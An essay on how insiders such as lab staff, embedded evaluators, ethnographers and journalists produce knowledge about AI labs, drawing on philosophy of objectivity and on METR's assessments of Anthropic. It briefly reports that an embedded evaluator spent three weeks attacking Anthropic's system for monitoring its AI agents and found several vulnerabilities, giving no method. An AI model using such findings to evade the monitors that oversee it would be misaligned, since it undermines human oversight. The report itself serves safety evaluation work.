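# Embedded Researchers in AI Labs and the Objectivity of Insider Knowledge

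## Who studies AI labs from the inside, and what would it mean for them to be objective?

An AI lab is a company, or a research group within one, that develops advanced AI models. Labs train and test these models in private, and often use them in their own research before anyone else can. The public therefore depends on insiders for much of what it knows about labs. An insider is anyone whose knowledge of a lab depends on access the public lacks: current and former staff, people on loan from other organisations, outside evaluators who work in the building, and researchers and reporters the lab has let in.

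In March 2026 an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that the AI lab Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision). Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that the exercise uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The evaluator could find them only because Anthropic had agreed to the visit. Anthropic's engineers knew the system better, but Anthropic pays them. An engineer who had resigned might have talked more freely, within the limits of any contract, but might also have left angry. People with no tie to the lab had never seen the system. Almost any question about the inside of a lab raises the same difficulty, because the people best placed to answer it take the lab's money, enter on its terms,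 have signed its contracts or have fallen out with it.

### Six positions

Researchers employed by a lab write much of what outsiders read about it, including its risk reports, the lab's published arguments about how dangerous its models are. These researchers know their own projects in detail and hear about other projects in meetings and corridors.

A secondee is a person whom one organisation temporarily lends to another. A government institute might lend a lab a security specialist for six months. The secondee answers to two managers and will need the goodwill of both.

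Embedded evaluators work for an outside body but spend a period inside a lab to assess its models or practices. Several labs began or promised such arrangements in 2026. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers, who study whether models do what their developers intend.

Visiting ethnographers study a lab's people as much as its product. They take part in a group's daily life and work for long periods and record what they see and hear, a method called participant observation. The classic laboratory studies were done in biology labs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge*, Karin Knorr Cetina spent a year with a plant science laboratory at Berkeley, and Bruno Latour and Steven Woolgar studied Roger Guillemin's neuroendocrinology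 laboratory at the Salk Institute. All three traced the small everyday interactions through which a group comes to accept something as a fact.

Journalists with access usually see less, and for a shorter time, through interviews, a tour, and perhaps a few weeks of sitting in. However, they can compare what the lab shows them with what other sources tell them privately. Former employees may have seen a great deal, but their knowledge stops on the day they left, and they often have to work from memory.

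Two kinds of contract term affect nearly all of these people. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) bars a person from sharing specified confidential information. A redaction right lets the lab remove information from a report before publication. The table shows typical arrangements, but individual contracts vary considerably.

| Position | Who pays | What they see | Who can stop publication | What they risk |
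|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed researcher | The lab, often partly in shares | Their own projects in depth, the rest unevenly | The lab, as employer | Job, shares, standing with colleagues |
| Secondee | Usually the home organisation, sometimes the lab | Whatever work the lab assigns | The lab and the home organisation | The placement, and their position on return |
| Embedded evaluator | An outside body, with money from donors, governments or fees | Systems, staff and documents relevant to the assessment | The lab, as far as its redaction right reaches | Future access, funding, lawsuits |
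| Visiting ethnographer | A university or research funder | Daily work and talk, wherever the lab admits them | The lab, if the access terms include review | Access, and the trust of the people they observed |
| Journalist with access | A news outlet or publisher | Arranged interviews and visits, plus private sources | The editor; the lab only over material it gave on conditions | Future access, sources, libel claims |
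| Former employee | A new employer or nobody, though they may still hold shares | Nothing new after departure | A court that enforces a contract | Lawsuits, shares, future work in the field |

None of these people has both a full view of the lab and the freedom to publish what they see. Employees see the most but have the least say over what gets published. A journalist's editor can print nearly anything, but the journalist may have seen only what the lab chose to show them.

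An overseer or researcher can also come to serve the interests, or adopt the outlook, of the organisation under study. This is called capture, and it can happen even when their pay comes from elsewhere and their contract is generous.

### Three meanings of "objective"

People who ask whether an insider is objective may mean any of three things. Philosophers have drawn similar distinctions for science in general, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* covers several of them at length.

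One test of objectivity is whether the person has a stake in the result, which is the concern behind conflict-of-interest rules. The historian Theodore Porter, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that the US National Academy of Sciences expects scientists to declare their financial holdings before they advise the government. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, says that embedded evaluators are independent only if no lab owns or governs their organisation or does other significant business with it, and no payment depends on the findings.

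Another test of objectivity is whether the person followed a procedure that others can check. Anyone who accepts the metre and the usual instruments will get the same height for the Eiffel Tower. Porter's historical work suggests why institutions adopt such procedures. Officials who lacked the standing to defend their own judgement turned to rules and numbers because the public could inspect those without having to trust the officials. But standard procedures fit badly where cases differ, and practices inside AI labs differ a lot.

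The remaining meaning of objectivity is getting the answer right. Regulators and readers ultimately want this, and it is the hardest to establish directly. The sociologist Harry Collins described the difficulty in his study of physicists trying to detect gravitational waves in the 1970s. They had to know that the detector worked to judge its results, but they could judge whether it worked only by whether its results were correct. The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that scientists do escape this circle, by calibrating their instruments and ruling out sources of error one at a time. An outsider who hears a claim about a lab can rarely do either, so they ask instead whether the speaker has a stake and whether anyone can check the work, and treat the answers as evidence about whether the claim is true.

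They are imperfect evidence, because an assessment can have one of the three properties without the others. For example, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR's staff come fairly close to having no stake, since they work for a nonprofit and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists holding no equity in the company as a requirement for evaluators, though they presumably want to be let in again. But readers cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that it wanted to keep out confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions about risk, and it added a table of the important evidence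 it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. Whether METR got the answer right is a separate question. By its own account, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides remained significantly uncertain.

A poorly supported conclusion can also be true. Anthropic's staff have an obvious stake in their company's risk reports. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 report on AI research and development and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report used a survey of how staff use the company's models. Although the survey was orderly and produced numbers, METR thought it gave little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*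 that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence. All of this counts against the report's argument, but its conclusion could still be true. Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher hostile to the idea of a single scientific method, used Galileo as an example. Galileo's telescopes were unreliable for looking at the heavens, and Feyerabend argued that the Church had the better arguments by the standards of the time.

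### Longino and the critical community

The philosopher Helen Longino thinks objectivity belongs to communities rather than to individual people or reports. In her view, a community is more objective the better its members can criticise one another's claims and change their minds as a result.

Longino points out in *How Values Can Be Good for Science* that data support a hypothesis only with the help of background assumptions. To treat a correlation between a hormone and a behaviour as evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour, one must already assume that hormones drive such processes and are not mere by-products of them. Similarly, when an AI lab's monitoring system flags very few bad actions, researchers must assume that the system would catch bad actions before they can treat the result as evidence that the lab's agents behave well. Researchers seldom state such assumptions and often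 do not notice making them. Social values and interests can enter scientific judgements through these assumptions, and no mechanical test will filter out their influence. Criticism from people who do not share an assumption can bring it into the open.

Longino gives four conditions for criticism to do this work:

- The community has recognised places for criticism. A published outside review of a risk report would be one.
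- Criticism has effects. Charnock and colleagues propose something of this sort when they recommend that a lab publish a follow-up report stating which of the evaluators' recommendations it will adopt, with a plan for doing so.
- Members share public standards, including aims, methods and ethical guidelines, and can challenge those standards as well.
- Intellectual authority is equal in a "tempered" way, so that critics get a hearing without anyone pretending that all of them are equally expert.

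On this account, an engineer who owns a lot of the lab's stock can contribute to objective knowledge, as long as well-informed people are free to criticize the engineer's claims. A scrupulous evaluator whose evidence stays secret contributes less. Heavy redaction therefore reduces objectivity even when everyone involved is honest.

Longino also argues that internal criticism misses assumptions that every member of a community shares. These assumptions may even grow stronger, because they appear to have survived criticism. She distinguishes narrow justification, where a claim has withstood criticism from every perspective inside the community, from broad justification, which includes outside perspectives as well. Lively debate among a lab's staff can supply only the narrow kind. This is a good reason to bring evaluators in, and a reason to want several who disagree. The AI Evaluator Forum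 asks labs to embed multiple organisations and let them publish how their conclusions differ from one another's and from employees'.

The main objection to Longino concerns who belongs to the community. Kitcher (2002), in *The Third Way*, admires much of her account but finds the part about equality very sketchy. He says that giving the uninformed an equal vote would be a disaster, and that Longino agrees but does not spell out an alternative. He adds that she conflates two problems with different remedies. Sometimes nobody thinks of the right hypothesis because a group has been excluded. Studies of dominance in primates focused on fights between males until women entered the field in numbers in the 1970s and showed, among other things, that apparently subordinate males could reproduce successfully by befriending females. The remedy in such cases is a wider mix of researchers. In other cases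 the research is accurate but serves only some people's interests, as when medicine neglects the infectious diseases of poor countries, and the remedy is up to whoever decides what to fund.

Both problems could arise at an AI lab, and access makes Kitcher's objection harder to answer there. A critic needs inside knowledge to be well informed, and the lab decides who gets it, so the lab helps choose its own qualified critics. In *A Defense of Longino's Social Epistemology*, Wray defends Longino against charges from Kitcher and others, and stresses that inquiry depends on processes that only a group can sustain. That seems right, but it does not settle who should belong to the group.

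### Harding and "strong objectivity"

Sandra Harding, a leading standpoint theorist, shares Longino's worry about assumptions that no one in a group questions. Standpoint theory holds that what people can know depends partly on their social position, and that inquiry which starts from the lives of marginalised people can reveal what dominant groups take for granted. In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, Harding (1993) argues that the usual scientific safeguards are too weak because they remove only the values on which qualified researchers differ. If everyone who counts as qualified benefits from the same social arrangement, the values that go with it remain. She also argues that the safeguards start too late, because they govern the testing of hypotheses but not the choice of problem.

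Sandra Harding's "strong objectivity" puts researchers on the "same critical, causal plane" as the things they study. She argues that they should look for the social causes of their own beliefs, including the ones they think are true, just as they would for the beliefs of the people they observe. This applies at every stage, from choosing a question to deciding when to stop collecting data. An embedded evaluator following this advice would ask why they spent three weeks studying one risk rather than another, where their idea of a normal lab came from, and whether they hoped to work for a lab.

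Harding was writing about gender, race and class, so applying her argument to AI labs takes some care. She especially values the "outsider within", a person committed to two agendas that partly conflict. An embedded evaluator fits that description but is hardly marginal in her sense. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised funding commitments of around $71 million in six months. Contract workers who rate a model's answers for an hourly wage would be a closer match, but none of the six positions in the table was designed for them.

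Critics, including Longino, have raised a deeper difficulty, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* discusses as the bias paradox. Standpoint theorists hold that nobody can judge from a neutral position, but also that some positions yield better knowledge than others. Without a neutral position, it is unclear who could establish that some are better. Kristina Rolin answers that the paradox assumes a standard of impartiality must rest on beliefs that don't depend on anyone's social position. Rolin argues that people can instead judge by assumptions they are entitled to hold by default in a given context. Rebecca Kukla argues that certain facts are easiest to perceive from certain positions. This is plausible for labs if taken case by case. Junior staff may know better than executives whether managers punish bad news, but this gives them no special authority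 on what a model can do.

Longino has also faced the charge of relativism. Some philosophers have argued that her account escapes it only by borrowing from standpoint theory. *Is Helen Longino's Contextual Empiricism a Feminist Philosophy of Science?* (2020) rejects this claim but finds that the two approaches converge in many respects.

AI evaluators can report part of what Harding wants on a form. *Audit Cards* (2025) offers a template for reporting their conflicts of interest, how they were selected and paid, how much access, time and money they had, and the assumptions behind their work. But evaluators can list only the assumptions they have noticed, and to find the rest they still need critics who do not share them.

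## How much of what is known about AI labs comes from insiders?

Much of what critics can question about an AI lab came first from someone who had access to it. Any percentage would depend on how the person counting separated one item from another. If a newspaper reports on a lab's safety testing using a leaked memo, a press office statement and an interview with a former employee, one researcher might count three insider sources and another a single piece of journalism. A count would also give the size of a lab's workforce the same weight as the failure rate of its monitoring system. Asking who produced each kind of knowledge, and whether anyone else could have produced it, is more useful than counting.

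Lab staff write the technical papers and risk reports, and embedded evaluators, journalists and former employees publish their own accounts. Courts and financial regulators can force people to disclose information, though mostly about money, contracts and who controls the company. Social scientists have described in detail how people build AI, but mostly at universities, small organisations and an earlier generation of companies. People without inside access can test a model after its release and measure things that a lab cannot easily hide, such as a power plant.

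The sociologist Alondra Nelson (2026) argues in *Field Theory* that AI systems are hard to examine because secrecy is profitable, not because they are too complex to be transparent. This is persuasive for facts that a lab already has on file, such as how many of its staff work on safety, but less so for why a model behaves as it does, which the lab's own researchers often cannot explain. Labs also have reasons for secrecy that are not purely commercial, such as preventing the theft of dangerous methods. But if Nelson is even partly right, the public's reliance on insiders is in part a policy choice, and laws requiring labs to publish more would reduce it.

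### Ethnographers in the laboratory

Many later studies of laboratories follow the example of *Laboratory Life* (Latour and Woolgar, 1979). Latour did the fieldwork, spending twenty-one months at the Salk Institute in California between October 1975 and August 1977. A senior scientist there gave him an office, a part-time job as a technician, and access to most discussions and to the laboratory's papers. Latour made it clear to everyone that he was taking notes on whatever went on.

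Latour noticed that technicians carried piles of documents from the benches to the offices at the end of each day, and that secretaries mailed a finished paper about every ten days. He and Woolgar came to see the laboratory as an unusual factory that produced papers. The scientists used instruments to turn animal tissue into traces and figures, then argued about what the figures meant. As colleagues came to accept a claim, they gradually stopped mentioning who had made it and on what evidence, until they treated it as a plain fact. A reader of the finished paper would see very little of the confusion and negotiation behind it. The same is presumably true of an AI lab's technical reports, and this is the main reason to want an observer inside the lab.

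Latour and Woolgar disclose their access bargain, the terms on which an organisation lets a researcher in. The Salk Institute paid for part of the research. Latour discussed early drafts with the scientists, and he and Woolgar changed most of the names and left out any anecdote they thought likely to cause social or political trouble. Those changes and omissions probably matter little to readers of a study of hormone research, but a regulator reading a study of an AI lab may most need the anecdotes likely to cause political trouble.

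Jonas Salk, who wrote the book's introduction, doubted parts of the argument but predicted that many laboratories would one day have an in-house philosopher or sociologist. Some technology companies did something similar. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman worked at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) for about twenty years from 1979. In her best-known study, she filmed people trying to use a photocopier with a built-in help system. Its designers had assumed that users follow a plan, so they programmed the machine to work out which step the user had reached and display the next instruction. But it could detect only a few actions, such as button presses, and could not tell when someone had misunderstood, so users got lost. Suchman concluded in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) that people treat plans as rough guides and improvise the rest, which undercut a common assumption in AI at the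 time.

An anthropologist writing in Anthropology News recalls a study of how people at a Silicon Valley law firm handled documents. Technology companies in the 1980s expected to automate "routine" office work soon and "knowledge work" much later, and the study gave the researchers a chance to challenge that division. So researchers close to industry could produce findings that contradicted the industry's beliefs. But Crooked Timber's *Observers Observed* (2023) points out that in-house teams may have no say over which products a company ships, so the company can use their work as a seal of approval. The same essay describes ethnographers in large technology firms who tend to see themselves as perpetual outsiders while helping those firms find new markets.

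Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist and the daughter of two computer scientists, worked among AI researchers at Stanford, Pittsburgh and elsewhere from the 1980s until her death in 1997. They built expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from interviews with human specialists. She found that when the builders described their own work, they counted thinking about problems and writing code but systematically left out the meetings, phone calls and administration that took up much of the day. Forsythe thought they were similarly selective when they interviewed the specialists, and so missed knowledge that people use without noticing. This would help to explain why expert systems tended to fail abruptly on questions just outside their range, which the builders called falling off the "knowledge cliff" and saw as a purely technical fault.

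Hess (1999), in *The Autonomy Question and the Changing Conditions of Social Scientific Work*, writes that Forsythe had some of the ethnographer's traditional autonomy in her first fieldwork, in Scotland, but lost it afterwards. Forsythe also studied the problem herself, asking in *Studying Those Who Study Us* why computing firms hire anthropologists and what the anthropologists find once they arrive.

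Florian Jaton's fieldwork is closer to current AI. From November 2013 to March 2016 he belonged to a laboratory at a European technical institute that designed image-processing algorithms. He told CaMP Anthropology that some of the scientists saw his study as a chance to present themselves more realistically. Jaton found that researchers settle much of what an algorithm will do before they write it. They first assemble a "ground truth", a set of images paired with the answers they have agreed to count as correct. They use it both to shape the algorithm and to measure how well it performs, so a high score shows that the algorithm agrees with choices its makers had already made. Research groups also inherit ground truths from one another, along with the choices built into them. An outsider can read the score, but would need good records, or to have been in the meetings, to learn what the group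 disagreed about when it built the ground truth.

Isak Engdahl's *Pixels and Weights*, a more recent laboratory ethnography of computer vision research, similarly reports that the people who created one benchmark dataset relied on a good deal of little-noticed work to coordinate their collaborators.

Yung-Hsuan Wu has proposed using this kind of fieldwork for oversight. *Capturing the Unobservable in AI Development* (2024) describes Wu's time, from October to December 2023, with the small AI lab of a Swiss-Maltese foundation that supports diplomats from small and developing states. Wu visited the lab in Belgrade twice and joined other meetings online. The developers were building a system that turns conference recordings into written reports, and Wu found that their definition of a good summary came from the handful of people they happened to consult. A linguist taught them to divide a session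 into questions and answers, and a debater taught them to divide each answer into key points and supporting facts. Wu, then a paid intern at the foundation, also contributed some ideas.

The lab's manager worried that the system might take a remark out of context and present a politician's personal opinion as a country's official position. He treated this as a performance problem. Wu argues that it was also an ethical problem, and that auditors who check the finished work against a list of principles would miss most of how the developers dealt with it. Wu therefore proposes "ethnographic audit trails". Programmers' software already logs each change to the code, and an ethnographer in the lab would keep a parallel record of why people made the important decisions and which alternatives they dropped.

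Wu concedes that the idea still needs testing and would take more resources than other kinds of audit. Three months in one small lab, with an observer who was helping to build the system, cannot show that it would work at a company with thousands of staff. People who know someone is keeping a record may also have awkward conversations elsewhere. Still, notes made at the time have a clear advantage over interviews held a year later, when everyone knows how the decision turned out.

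### Studying up

In 1972 the anthropologist Laura Nader published "Up the Anthropologist", an essay asking why her colleagues studied the poor so much more than the powerful. She called studying the powerful "studying up", and suggested that researchers ask why some people are so rich as well as why others are poor. She also thought that citizens of a democracy needed to know how powerful institutions worked. Nader anticipated the objection that powerful people are busy, scattered and unwilling to be studied. She answered that anthropologists had overcome difficult access before, and that they could use documents and interviews where they could not join in daily life.

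The difficulty is greater than that answer suggests, because companies restrict entry and have legal departments. Latour chose his laboratory mainly because a senior scientist was generous to him, and Knorr Cetina chose hers, at Berkeley, because someone there was willing to have her. The ethnographic record therefore describes laboratories that were willing to admit an observer, and careful fieldwork cannot correct for the absence of those that were not.

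Long, independent fieldwork is especially scarce at frontier labs, the ones that build the most capable models, partly because their methods are worth a lot of money and they work fast. Wu also noticed that the more useful the observer was as a programmer, the more the lab trusted him and let him see, which Wu calls a "skill-to-access ratio." If that holds elsewhere, the ethnographers who could see the most of a frontier lab are the ones it would most like to hire.

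Another problem is that embedded research can take years to publish. Jaton left his laboratory in 2016, and his book came out in 2021. An AI lab would have replaced its models many times in that period, so a study of how staff test a particular model would be out of date by the time it was published. A study of how managers respond to bad news might stay relevant for longer.

Fieldwork of this kind was still hard to find in 2025 and 2026. Cearns (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, surveys the anthropology of AI under three headings: the ideas people build into the technology, the ways different cultures make sense of it, and its social effects. The daily work of frontier labs is not one of them. Her examples include a Buddhist memorial service for robot dogs in Japan and a British local authority that used software to predict which children were at risk. Embedded evaluators now get some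 of the access that ethnographers lack, but they have stayed for weeks rather than years, and their task has been to assess a particular risk rather than to describe how a group works.

A researcher can study a secretive laboratory without going in. In the late 1980s the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied nuclear weapons scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. He could not enter the classified areas, so he lived in the town and got to know the staff. The writer Jasmine Sun takes a similar approach in San Francisco, which she calls an "anthropology of disruption". She goes to the AI industry's parties and interviews people from its various factions.

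Sun told 80,000 Hours, which produces a podcast, that she had held a series of hour-long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at frontier labs, some of them friends and others strangers. She asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school, and almost all, whatever their politics, said they had no idea. Most people she knows in the industry expect AI to displace a great many workers within a few years. When she asked why they kept building it, the more common answer was that AI done well would end disease and make life much better. Many also thought that somebody else would build it if they did not, and some wanted a financial stake before the disruption came. A smaller number, including influential people, seemed not to mind whether humans stayed in charge.

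A lab is unlikely to publish this sort of thing about its own staff, and employees might not say it in a survey run by their employer. But readers have to trust Sun's account, because she cannot name the speakers. Some of them may have been showing off. When an interviewer raised this with Sun, she accepted that a phrase like "permanent underclass" is partly an edgy joke, though she thinks such jokes let people express what they feel unable to say directly. Her own interviews are also better evidence of what lab researchers believe than of what their labs do.

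Her account of people's career choices is easier to check. Sun says she has watched many independent writers and policy thinkers take jobs at AI labs. A friend doing a PhD at Berkeley told her that about half of the friend's cohort had decided to finish early to join one. This is second-hand, but the department could confirm or refute it from its records. If it is typical, the labs are hiring many of the people who might otherwise have studied them from outside.

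### What labs find out about themselves

Labs do some social science of their own. Anthropic's societal impacts team studies how people use the company's Claude models and how that use affects work and society. In August 2025 its researchers studied their own colleagues. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports the results of a survey of 132 engineers and researchers, interviews with 53 of them, and an analysis of how staff used Claude Code, the company's programming tool.

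The researchers posted the survey on internal Slack channels, which brought 68 responses. They also picked 20 teams from the organisational chart and messaged 207 people directly, of whom 64 (31%) replied. They interviewed the first 53 people who responded. This gave them a good spread of teams, but people with strong feelings about Claude were probably more likely to take part.

On average, staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. They estimated it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%. They thought 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. Even so, more than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work.

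The researchers compared these answers with 200,000 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from February and August 2025. Between those months, Claude's longest run of actions without human input rose from an average of 9.8 actions per session to 21.2, and the number of human turns fell from 6.2 to 4.1. So staff were indeed supervising each task less closely. The transcripts cannot show whether they got more done, because the sampling method captured changes in the mix of tasks but not in the total amount of work. As evidence on output, Anthropic points to a 67% rise in the number of code changes merged per engineer per day when its engineers adopted Claude Code, but this figure does not measure how useful the changes were.

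The interviews are more revealing than the averages, and they include remarks unflattering to the product that a company seeking only good publicity would have left out. Engineers worried about losing the skills they needed to check Claude's work. One person described "coming to work every day to put myself out of a job". Another, a senior engineer, was sad that junior colleagues asked fewer questions, though about half of those interviewed said collaboration in their team had not changed.

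Anthropic also published the questions from its *Claude at Work Survey*. The company first asked respondents for their names, and it acknowledges that staff may have exaggerated Claude's benefits because their answers were not anonymous. It also asked how much of their work had involved "Claude/other AI tools" a year earlier, but its article presents the answers as use of Claude alone. The difference is probably small at a company that makes Claude, but publishing the questionnaire lets readers notice it. Outsiders still cannot see the individual answers or the transcripts.

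Outsiders also cannot tell what else the company has studied. Anthropic chose the topic, employed both the researchers and the people they questioned, held all the data and decided to publish. If it had shelved another study with embarrassing results, the public would have no way of knowing. Anthropic also controls the data in its research on customers. Its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) links people's survey answers to records of how they use Claude, through a system designed to protect privacy. Outside academics could run the survey, but they would need Anthropic's agreement to get the usage records.

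### Eight facts and their first sources

The eight facts below illustrate some of the different kinds of sources for claims about labs and their staff. Each fact represents a different kind of source, so the share that comes from insiders does not indicate insiders' share of such claims in general.

- In 2025 Anthropic's staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work. This comes from a company statement. Only Anthropic holds the answers and the usage records, though it could let an outside team repeat the survey anonymously.
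- In March 2026 Anthropic's monitoring system had several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This comes from METR's embedded evaluator. Anthropic's engineers could reproduce the attacks, and so could another evaluator if the company let one in.
- OpenAI's exit paperwork threatened departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. Vox reported this in May 2024 and published leaked documents. Other leavers could compare their own copies.
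- The memo that OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote in 2023 against its chief executive, Sam Altman, ran to 52 pages and drew most of its screenshots from one colleague. Sutskever said so in sworn testimony in 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The directors who received the memo could confirm its length, and the colleague, Mira Murati, could confirm what she supplied.
- OpenAI lost roughly $12 billion between July and September 2025. Journalists worked this out from a securities filing by Microsoft, which had to report its share of OpenAI's losses. Anyone can redo the arithmetic, but only the companies and their accountants can see the figures behind it.
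- Safety researchers at OpenAI sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Jan Leike, who had helped to lead them, wrote this when he resigned in May 2024. His former teammates could support or dispute it, and the company's own records would probably settle it.
- People who build AI leave much of their work out when they describe it. This is an ethnographer's finding, from Forsythe's research on expert systems. Another ethnographer could look for the same pattern in a present-day lab, given permission.
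- In spring 2025 the AI lab xAI was running more than 30 gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis, although it had applied for permits for only 15. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a campaign group, made this outside measurement by photographing the site from the air with a thermal camera. Anyone who hired a plane could have repeated it.

Only the turbines could be discovered without an insider. The other seven cases differ a lot in how many people could check them. Many former OpenAI employees had copies of the exit paperwork and little reason to protect the company, but the 59% figure rests on data that one company holds.

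Repetition can hide how few sources a claim has. A figure from a staff survey of 132 people may turn up in newspapers, policy papers and other companies' presentations, and each new mention makes it look better established, although they all rely on the same survey. Repetition adds no evidence, so the way to judge how well supported a claim is is to count its original sources.

The eight also differ in how much control the lab had over what became public. Anthropic chose to publish its survey, but OpenAI's losses came out without the company deciding to publish them, and Sutskever was answering a lawyer's questions under oath. Such disclosures are valuable because the company cannot simply withhold them when they are embarrassing. So far, though, they have mostly concerned money and boardroom disputes. The public still depends mainly on a lab's staff, and on the evaluators the lab agrees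 to admit, to learn whether its safeguards work.

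## What do insiders know better than outsiders, and where do they go wrong?

The public relies on insiders for most of what it knows about AI labs. Insiders see models, data and internal arguments that nobody else sees, but they still misjudge some things, including how much work they get done. Sociologists were debating whether members of a group understand it best long before AI labs existed. METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 is a good case for testing their ideas.

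### Merton on insiders and outsiders

In 1972 the American sociologist Robert Merton published "Insiders and Outsiders", an essay about who can understand a social group. At the time, some scholars and activists in the United States argued that only Black historians could understand Black history, and others made similar claims about women. Merton called this the insider doctrine. The strong form is that a group's members have a monopoly on knowledge about it. In the milder form, outsiders can learn the same things, but only with more effort and risk.

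Merton rejected the strong form mainly because nobody belongs to just one group. If only Black scholars can understand Black people, then only Black women can understand Black women, and only young Black women can understand young Black women. Taken far enough, this reasoning implies that people can study only themselves. It would also rule out Black scholars writing about white society. Merton borrowed a saying Max Weber also liked, that one need not be Caesar to understand Caesar.

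Merton also criticized the view that only outsiders can see a group clearly because they have no loyalty to it. Outsiders belong to other groups and bring those groups' assumptions with them. The belief that outsiders see more clearly has a long history. Francis Bacon warned that people absorb errors from the company they keep, and Georg Simmel thought a stranger could judge a community more freely than its members. In the 1930s, the Carnegie Corporation sought a foreigner to study race in America and chose the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal. Merton concluded that scholars should stop asking whether insiders or outsiders have sole access to the truth and ask what each can contribute.

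Much of this applies to AI labs, which contain many groups. An engineer who trains models may know little more than a newspaper reader about how the security team works. However, Merton assumed that outsiders who worked hard enough could learn most of what members know. A historian can read letters and interview people, but an outsider can't learn through study how well an unreleased model performs if the lab keeps the scores secret. For facts like that, the strong insider doctrine is nearly true. The obstacle is secrecy, though, since an outsider who saw the scores could understand them.

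### Talking the language of a craft

Visitors who get past the secrecy still have to understand what people tell them. Harry Collins, the sociologist of gravitational-wave physics, and his colleague Robert Evans introduced the term "interactional expertise" for the understanding a visitor can reach, which is the ability to talk competently about a craft without practising it. They contrast it with "contributory expertise", the ability to do the work.

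People acquire interactional expertise by talking with practitioners for a long time. Collins and Evans think reading the technical literature is a poor substitute, because a reader cannot tell which papers specialists ignore or which results they privately doubt. Anyone who tries to understand a lab from its publications alone has the same problem.

In 2006 Collins and his colleagues described a test of the idea, with Collins as the subject. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven questions about the field, and Collins and another physicist each wrote answers. Nine specialists read both sets without knowing who had written which. Seven could not tell which were the physicist's, and the other two picked Collins as the physicist. By then he had been talking to these scientists, on and off, for more than thirty years.

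Philosophers have disputed how much of a practice someone can learn through talk alone. Hubert Dreyfus doubted that anyone could fully master the language of a practice without physical experience of it. For people who oversee AI labs, a bigger problem is probably that the specialists themselves judge who is fluent. Collins passed because he answered as a physicist would, so if the physicists had all shared a mistake, he would have done best by repeating it. A visitor who learns to talk like a lab's researchers may also pick up their blind spots.

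Embedded evaluators start from a better position than Collins did, since many of them run experiments on AI models for a living. But few have trained a model at a frontier lab's scale, and they get only weeks to learn how a particular lab works.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before, and how much of the speedup came from AI helping with the research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, staff numbers, use of AI, and the computing power used to train models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, mostly for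 data analysis.

METR called the access Anthropic gave it unprecedented. In a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR lists measurements from several stages of training, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR worked from records and conversations and neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself.

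The main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI. The index combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny describes this rate as roughly two years of past progress in one year.

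The interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Brinsa notes that the estimate also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well.

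When METR included models from all developers in the analysis, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that its models might be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The estimate also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025, so an ordinary pace afterward would look fast by comparison.

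METR based its overall conclusion on more than this index. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. The limit to well-specified tasks matters because benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, and METR was unsure how far the gains carried over to messier work.

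The cause of the acceleration is still harder to establish. METR was confident that it was not faster growth in training compute. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher told the team that hiring was probably the biggest. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but Anthropic's own staff had reached no consensus. They described "signs of life" from models working alone, but METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people.

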